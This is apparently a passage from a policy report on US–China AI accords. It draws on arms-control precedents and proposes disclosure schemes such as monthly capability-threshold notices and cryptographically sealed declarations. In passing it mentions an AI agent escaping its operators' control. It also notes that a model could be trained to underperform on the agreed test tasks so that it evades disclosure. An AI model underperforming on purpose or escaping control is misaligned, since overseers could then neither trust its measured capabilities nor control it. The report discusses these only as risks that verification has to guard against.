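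Some of the conduct was visible without disclosure, because victims find intruders in their networks and hire companies such as FireEye to remove them. Its purpose was much harder to determine. FireEye often could not tell whether stolen navigation technology would serve a Chinese manufacturer or the Chinese navy, and only helping the manufacturer would break the pledge. This problem is worse for the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. Other countries may see a drone strike, but not whether a person chose the target, approved a machine's suggestion or played no part.

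### Twenty years of hidden germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. Members did not have to declare what they held, and nobody could inspect them. (Since the late 1980s members have been expected to file annual returns, but many do not.) The Soviet Union signed at once and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through institutes that posed as civilian laboratories. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

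In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials said in 1980 that they suspected a leak from the plant, but scientists outside the government disagreed about the evidence for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet researcher, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a biological weapons programme far larger than Western governments had imagined. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, two decades after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

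R Street overstates the treaty's role when it treats the breach of the germ weapons convention as the worst outcome an agreement can have, on the grounds that the countries that obeyed never saw it coming. President Nixon had renounced American germ weapons in November 1969, before there was a treaty to obey, mainly because his advisers thought they had little military use. The United States would therefore probably have had none in 1979 with or without the convention.

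The treaty may still have done harm through false reassurance, by leading governments to prepare less than they would have without it. Western countries did little in the 1970s and 1980s to protect civilians against deliberate epidemics, and some officials found it hard to believe that Moscow would breach a treaty it had helped to write. It is impossible to say how much more they would have done without the treaty.

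The convention is the closest of these precedents to a pledge about dangerous AI. A germ weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory, much as a data centre that trains an attack model looks like one that trains a translation model. The main difference is that American and Chinese companies publish a great deal about their commercial models, which makes those models easier to check. Military models lack that openness, so for them the comparison is uncomfortably close.

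### From the hotline to launch notices

Supporters of modest accords can point to one sequence in which US–Soviet agreements plainly did become more demanding:

| Year | Agreement | What each side had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline | Keep a direct line open, with no duty to use it |
| 1971 | Nuclear accidents | Report at once any accident that might set off one of its nuclear weapons; announce in advance missile tests that would fly beyond its territory towards the other side |
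| 1987 | Risk reduction centres | Staff a permanent office in its capital to exchange notices |
| 1988 | Launch notification | Give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea |
| 1989 | Dangerous military activities | Take care with lasers near the other's forces, and avoid harmful interference with command networks |

The hotline proved useful early. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty in the eastern Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders could watch the aircraft and see that this was true. An AI channel might one day carry a similar message about an agent that has escaped its operators' control, but the recipient would have more trouble confirming it.

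The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles the 1963 US–Soviet hotline, since neither published text obliges anyone to send a message. The Soviet case suggests that the next step is to specify which incidents must be reported, as Washington and Moscow did for accidents in 1971. By 1988 each was also announcing routine missile launches, so the other knew about a test before its radar detected the missile.

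But the order of events does not show that one agreement led to the next. The hotline came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and McGuire argues that US–Russian nuclear talks had produced nothing substantive until that crisis. The 1971 agreement came during a thaw, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles. Most of the later growth happened under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending. A hotline was open throughout the bad years between 1979 and 1985 but did not bring the two sides closer to another major agreement in that time.

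China is a counterexample. Its presidents have had a direct line to the White House since 1998, the year the two countries signed their maritime agreement. They did not agree on detailed rules for ships until 2014, and they have not made an agreement about their nuclear arsenals like the 1988 US–Soviet agreement on missile launches.

Growth at either speed might be too slow for AI. If the new channel developed at the hotline's pace, it would acquire a duty to report accidents in 2034 and lead to routine advance notices in 2051. McGuire writes that the best models double in capability every four months. The governments could move faster if a serious incident frightened them, as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow, but the accord is meant to prevent such incidents.

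A modest agreement can also reduce the demand for a better one. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Fallout, which had been the public's main complaint, largely disappeared. The United States then carried out more tests underground than it had in total before the ban, and a treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996. Some supporters of a full ban later regretted the partial one, though a full ban was probably unachievable in 1963 because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections.

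### When would the reassurance cost more than the channel is worth?

A calculation with invented numbers shows what would have to be true for a modest accord to do more harm than good. It covers the next five years and measures damage to the United States in arbitrary units.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that one country mistakes an AI accident for an attack and retaliates, causing 100 units of harm, and that a working channel would prevent one such clash in four. The channel would then reduce expected harm by 0.20 × 100 × 0.25, or 5 units.

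Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that China is hiding a dangerous system that will do 400 units of damage, whether by design or by accident. With ordinary precautions, the expected damage is 40 units. If the accord leads American officials to relax and the damage rises by a fraction *x*, false reassurance adds 40 × *x* units of expected damage. The accord breaks even when 40 × *x* = 5, or *x* = 12.5 percent. It is better than no accord only if the relaxation increases the damage by less than that.

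The break-even point moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Invented case | Value of the accord | Expected damage from a hidden system | Break-even increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working channel | 5 | 40 | 12.5% |
| Beijing answers only half the calls | 2.5 | 40 | 6.25% |
| A promise with no channel, worth 1 unit as a standard to appeal to | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Washington can see most dangers for itself, so the chance of a hidden one is 2% | 5 | 8 | 62.5% |
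| The hidden system does ten times the damage | 5 | 400 | 1.25% |

The case in which Washington can see for itself resembles the Incidents at Sea Agreement, where false reassurance was almost impossible because lookouts could check. The bare promise resembles the Biological Weapons Convention, which had little room for error. The final case should trouble people who expect catastrophe from hidden AI only if they also think a misread accident would be fairly mild. If a mistaken retaliation could become a nuclear war, the channel becomes more valuable too.

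The same calculation can include the hope that a modest accord will grow into a fuller one. Suppose a fuller accord with disclosure is worth 50 units and has a 10 percent chance if the governments sign nothing now. If the modest accord raises that chance to 15 percent, its value increases by 2.5 units and the break-even point in the first case rises to 18.75 percent. If it satisfies the political demand and lowers the chance to 5 percent, its value decreases by 2.5 units and the break-even point falls to 6.25 percent. It is unclear from the historical record which is more likely.

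Washington's actions since September suggest that *x* is small at present. It tightened its chip rules days before the Shenzhen meeting, and few in Congress trust Beijing to keep its promises. With so little trust for Beijing to exploit, the incident channel is probably better than nothing, even if Beijing shares little through it. The promise of human control over military decisions is harder to judge, because its benefit is so small that even a slight loss of vigilance could outweigh it.

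Trump's joint guardrails could change this calculation, because American companies would have to act on a Chinese promise. If they slowed their work on defences and this raised the damage from a hidden Chinese system by 30 percent, expected damage would rise by 12 units, more than the channel's benefit of 5. If disclosure reduced the chance of a hidden system from 10 percent to 3, expected damage before that rise would fall to 12 units and the rise itself to 3.6, less than the channel's benefit. On these figures, the guardrails and the channel together would be worse than no accord if the chance of a hidden system were above about 4 percent.

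## What is the least disclosure that would recover the losses?

Washington and Beijing are unlikely to hand over full test reports or lists of their chips soon, but each could disclose much less and still recover part of what the present accords lose. Either government could send a yes-or-no threshold notice, have its developers publish risk reports in a shared format, leave test results with a third party, or seal a declaration now and open it years later.

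### A yes or no every month

The two governments would have to agree on a test before they could exchange threshold notices. Suppose they choose 40 attacks on well-defended computer networks and set the threshold at 20 completed without human help. On the first of each month, each government sends the other a one-word answer through the incident channel, saying whether any model in its country, including in-house models, has reached the threshold. The answer doesn't name the model or its developer.

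The monthly "no" matters as much as the "yes". If governments reported only when the answer was yes, silence could mean either that no model had crossed the threshold or that officials had chosen not to report one. A government that has to answer every month can hide such a model only by lying, and a defector or a later inspection could expose the lie.

The agreement would need a separate deadline for reporting a yes, perhaps 24 hours after the test, because a yes should not wait for the end of the month. OpenAI published its first warning about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026, so a notice on 1 September would have reached Beijing 25 days after the public warning.

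The recipient learns little beyond a date, but both sides could still abuse the notice. A government could falsely answer no to hide a weapon, or yes to try to frighten its rival, as Khrushchev did with his boasts about missiles. The recipient could send spies to look for the model, or cite the notice as a reason to tighten chip controls. Developers could train a model to do badly on the 40 tasks. To prevent this, each government might write its own tasks to a shared specification and keep them secret, though the two governments' answers would then be harder to compare.

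### What missile launch notices show

Nuclear powers already send each other short notices before they test long-range missiles. Under their 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads were expected to land. They did not have to say how accurate the missile was or what they hoped to learn from the test.

Launch notices have outlasted most of US–Russian arms control. Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper et al., 2026) reports that neither side has accused the other of stopping its launch notices. Russia even gave notice in 2024 before it fired an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. Under the START treaty of 1991, each country also shared telemetry,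 the measurements that a missile transmits in flight, which is closer to sharing a set of evaluation results than to the bare yes of a launch notice. That fuller exchange ended when the telemetry provisions lapsed in December 2009.

China accepted a similar duty in 2009, in an agreement with Russia. Russia had pressed for it because most Chinese tests of intercontinental missiles fly north or north-east, towards Russian territory. Each country must give at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a ballistic missile in certain directions if the missile's range is above 2,000 kilometres, and a second notice within 48 hours after the launch. They keep the notices confidential and meet once a year to review the system. In 2020 they extended the agreement to December 2030.

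The 2009 agreement also lets each side skip one notice in the first five years and two a year after that. A similar exemption might make a threshold notice easier to accept in Beijing, and in the Pentagon, because each side could leave out a military model. But it would probably hide a much larger share of AI models than of missile tests. China tested more ballistic missiles in 2021 than the rest of the world combined, so two omissions a year hide very little of its testing. If only two or three Chinese models crossed a threshold in a year, two omissions could hide most or all of them.

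China has no such agreement with the United States. Alberque and colleagues suggest that it may fear helping American intelligence agencies know when and where to watch. Chinese officials may also want to avoid drawing attention to how many tests China conducts, or worry that Washington would take more risks in East Asia if it felt safer there. China's Pacific test in September 2024 was an exception, as it reportedly warned the United States along with other countries.

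Launch notices are much easier to verify than threshold notices. Satellites and radar can detect a long-range missile, so a country that fails to announce a launch will probably get caught, whereas no sensor can detect a model passing a test inside a laboratory.

India and Pakistan's experience shows the danger of a narrow definition. Since 2005 they have promised at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement leaves out cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace. India did not use its hotlines with Pakistan and acknowledged the accident only 48 hours later. A disclosure threshold based only on cyberattack capability would similarly miss a model whose main danger was in biology.

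### One form for developers in both countries

Instead of writing to each other, the governments could have their developers publish the same form. It might record which agreed tests were run on a model, when, with what tools and with what result, and whether the company already uses the model in-house. Anyone could read it, including researchers who might question the figures. American companies would reveal little they don't already publish, while Chinese developers would reveal more, especially about unreleased models.

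A company could abuse the form by waiting until release day to file it, leaving out an awkward result, or exaggerating a good one to impress investors. Criminals would read the form too, so companies should report scores but not the methods behind a successful attack.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to file such forms every year. The returns now cover secure laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease and vaccine plants. Participation has been poor but is improving. No more than half of the members filed in any year before 2021. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports 106 returns in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by mid-August 2025, out of 189 members.

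The quality of the returns is a bigger problem. For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024) interviewed 53 experts, most of whom work with national delegations. Many worried about false or missing information. Several thought that governments share only what they choose to, and some said governments rarely report anything others could not find elsewhere. Some errors are unintentional, because countries disagree about what counts as biodefence. But nobody has the job of checking a return and asking the government to explain it.

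Few people make much use of the returns either. The convention's support staff publish figures on participation but have neither the money nor the authority to analyse what governments wrote. Even rich governments may read only the returns that interest them. Outsiders can't analyse most of the returns, because only 31 of the 104 that Shearer and colleagues counted for 2023 were public. According to CBW Events, there is broad agreement that the returns are not detailed enough to judge whether a country is obeying the treaty.

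With only two governments, a missing AI report would be obvious, so low participation would be less of a problem than it is among 189 members. The other weaknesses could easily recur. Each government would need staff to read the other's reports and a right to ask follow-up questions. They would also have to update the form often, since an AI form as old as the biological ones would predate ChatGPT by more than a decade. Delegates at a United Nations meeting in August 2025 heard that the biological forms were last changed in 2011, and only in very minor ways.

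The returns do help the governments that file them. Delegates told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the information had shown them what was going on in their own countries and whom to ask about it. The US and Chinese governments might benefit in the same way.

The two countries already have some common ground for a disclosure form. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents and found strong overlap in concern about how little users know about AI systems. One Chinese standard, for example, requires developers to disclose certain facts about their models. But openness to customers is much easier to accept than openness to a rival government. The documents were also collected in April 2024, before Trump revoked the Biden order, one of the most important American texts.

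### Letting someone else hold the results

The governments could instead send full test results to an outside body, perhaps an office in a neutral country, that would keep them secret and alert both governments only when a model passed the agreed threshold. Each government would learn about as much from the alert as from a direct notice. The body could also check that the results made sense, compare the two countries' methods and preserve the records for later inspectors.

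A joint body would be a tempting target for spies, who could find both countries' secrets in one place. Its staff might leak results or favour one side. American and Chinese companies would have to trust foreign officials with information that they hesitate to give their own governments.

The United States and Russia tried something similar with missiles. In June 2000 they agreed to run a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from the two countries' early-warning systems around the clock. They never got it working, which Alberque and colleagues blame on disputes over missile defence, money, legal liability and tax. The simpler launch notices continued without it. A neutral office might avoid some of these disputes, but the two governments would first have to find a country that both trusted.

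Cryptography could partly replace the holder. In secure multiparty computation, parties that distrust each other calculate a joint answer without revealing their data to each other. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) includes this method among the tools for checking warhead agreements. The two governments could use it to find out whether at least one of them had a model above the threshold. If both did, neither would learn anything about the other, because each would already know that the answer was yes. Two close rivals above the threshold would therefore not learn that they were close, and it was learning this that made notices dangerous in the race models.

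This rule has a serious drawback for Washington. If an American model crossed the threshold first, as seems likely, the answer would stay yes whatever Chinese laboratories did, so American officials would get no warning when a Chinese model crossed it. Any rule that did give the leading country this warning would also reveal that its rival was catching up.

### Sealing one entry

*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) found most states reluctant to make baseline declarations of their warheads. North Korea had a particularly strong reason to refuse, because the complete list of nuclear sites that the United States wanted would also have served as a list of targets if talks collapsed.

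Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, proposed that North Korea write the whole list at the start but reveal it one site at a time. Meanwhile, the United States would hold a short code that it could use to detect any change to the list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes this escrow among the cryptographic ideas relevant to AI agreements.

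Suppose Beijing wants to seal this invented entry: "Closed model 7, tested 20 November 2026, completed 4 of 40 agreed tasks." The procedure has four steps.

1. Beijing adds a long random number to the entry and keeps it secret. Washington supplies another random number, which later proves that Beijing made the seal after receiving it.

2. A computer puts the entry and both numbers through a hash function, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a short code. A typical code has 256 bits, or 64 characters. The same text always produces the same code, but changing the 4 to a 5 would produce a completely different one.

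3. Beijing gives Washington the code and keeps the entry. American officials cannot work backwards from the code to the text.

4. In 2030, Washington asks to see the entry. Beijing hands over the text and its random number. American officials put them through the same formula, with their own number, and compare the result with the code they received in 2026.

If the codes match, Beijing has not altered the entry, for example by changing the result from 4 tasks to 14.

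Beijing's random number prevents American officials from guessing the result. Without it, if they could guess the rest of the wording, they could instantly compute the codes for all 41 possible results, from 0 to 40, and see which one matched. A secret 256-bit random number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try.

### Sealing a whole declaration

Beijing could seal thousands of entries with a single code. With four entries, a computer first hashes each one into its own code. It then hashes the codes for entries 1 and 2 together, does the same for entries 3 and 4, and hashes the two results into a top code. Washington would receive only the top code.

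To open entry 4, Beijing reveals the entry's text and random number, the code for entry 3, and the joint code for entries 1 and 2. American officials can then recalculate the top code and check it, but they learn nothing about the contents of the other three entries.

An entry can also have layers. Philippe and colleagues give the example of a weapons store, with its location and type in the outer layer and the number of warheads in the inner one. For an AI model, Beijing could first reveal whether the model had passed the threshold, and reveal the exact score only before inspectors retested it. The two sides could repeat this every month and include in each declaration a code for the previous one, so that neither side could later replace an earlier declaration.

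The method depends on a secure hash function. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same code under an older function, SHA-1. A government that could do this might prepare two versions of an entry and later reveal whichever suited it. Each side could therefore choose a function it trusted, and they could combine the two so that the seal holds as long as either one is secure.

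### What the seal does not prove

Sealing proves that a record is unchanged, not that it is true or complete. If Beijing recorded that the model had completed 4 tasks when it had completed 24, the codes would still match in 2030. Inspectors could discover the lie only by testing a preserved copy of the model or finding other evidence from the time.

The same limit applies to a zero-knowledge proof, a method for showing that hidden data obeys a rule without revealing the data. Beijing could in principle use one to prove that every score in its sealed declaration was below 20. But the proof would cover only the numbers Chinese officials had written down, so a false score below 20 would also pass.

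Philippe and colleagues propose a partial solution to missing entries. They cover the map of North Korea with 151,200 points, about a mile apart, and give each one an entry. They expect only 100 to 200 real sites, so most entries would be marked empty. If American intelligence suspected a secret plant, Washington would name the place and North Korea would have to prove whether it had declared a site there. If it had not, inspectors would visit.

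This would work for Chinese data centres, which also have fixed locations. A model has no fixed location, but the declaration could have an entry for each developer in each month. With 30 developers, that makes 360 entries a year, some of which might read "no model tested". If American officials later heard that one company had a dangerous model in March 2027, they could ask to see its entry for that month. Beijing could not add the model afterwards. The declaration would still not cover a secret military laboratory outside the list of 30.

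A government could also refuse to open an entry, or claim to have lost the random number. The agreement would have to treat both as breaches. Beijing would probably want to choose which entries to open, but Washington would learn more if they were chosen at random.

Either Washington or Beijing could publish a sealed AI declaration without waiting for the other. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state could limit its deployed missiles in a similar way, without any treaty partner. The state would publish protected declarations, use public random numbers to choose some silos, and allow satellites to photograph those silos empty. Satellites could not, however, confirm the contents of an AI declaration.

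### What Beijing might accept

Chinese experts have so far responded mainly to the incident channel. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao said the American proposal did not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that they were both vulnerable. He also wanted them to agree on how to classify incidents. The same reasoning could support a threshold notice, though he was not discussing one. Xiao Qian's idea of messages about unexpected model behaviour is closer to such a notice.

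Poor relations between the two governments make even a short notice difficult to agree on. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of copying American models in "malicious campaigns". The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, and China called the charge groundless. Beijing would probably not want to tell Washington which of those companies had just built a dangerous model, so it is more likely to accept a notice that doesn't name the company.

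American specialists also favor modest steps. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan called his cautious approach "selective sharing" and said it could draw on public information about worrying incidents. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because negotiators lacked the necessary data. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), which reported both remarks, also cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by only about 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. If the gap has narrowed that much, notices from Beijing would be more useful to Washington.

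A threshold notice backed by a sealed record is probably the least disclosure that would provide both early warning and later verification. Every month, Beijing and Washington would each tell the other whether any of its models had crossed an agreed capability threshold, and send a code computed from the sealed record. The recipient could act on a yes at once. Years later, inspectors could open the records behind the noes and retest some of the models. A government could still lie, but the code would expose any later change to its record.

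This would help less with American support. Members of Congress could not accuse the president of giving Beijing test results, because the code reveals none. But he would have little to show them until somebody opened an entry. Published reports would do more for public support, since Americans would see everything that Beijing saw.

The scores below are rough judgments, from 0 (no help) to 3 (a great deal of help). The scores for warning are based on the assumption that governments mostly tell the truth.

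| Option | Early warning | Later verification | US support | Acceptability to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold notice | 2: can arrive before any harm, but Washington can't check a no | 1: leaves dated answers that later evidence could contradict | 2: gives away little, though critics could attack an early notice about a secret model | 2: is short and confidential, like the notices China sends Russia, but might help American spies |
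| Reports in a common format | 1: may appear only on release day | 2: gives scores that others can try to reproduce | 3: lets Congress and voters read what Beijing reads | 1: exposes unreleased Chinese models to everyone |
| Results held by a third party | 2: allows a prompt alert if developers report quickly | 2: keeps detailed records out of both governments' hands | 1: requires American companies to trust a foreign body with secrets | 1: takes control away from Beijing, and no holder is an obvious choice |
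| Sealed declaration | 0: tells the recipient nothing until somebody opens it | 3: fixes a detailed baseline that inspectors can test later | 1: protects secrets but offers voters nothing to see for years | 2: reveals nothing at first, though Beijing may resist opening entries at random |
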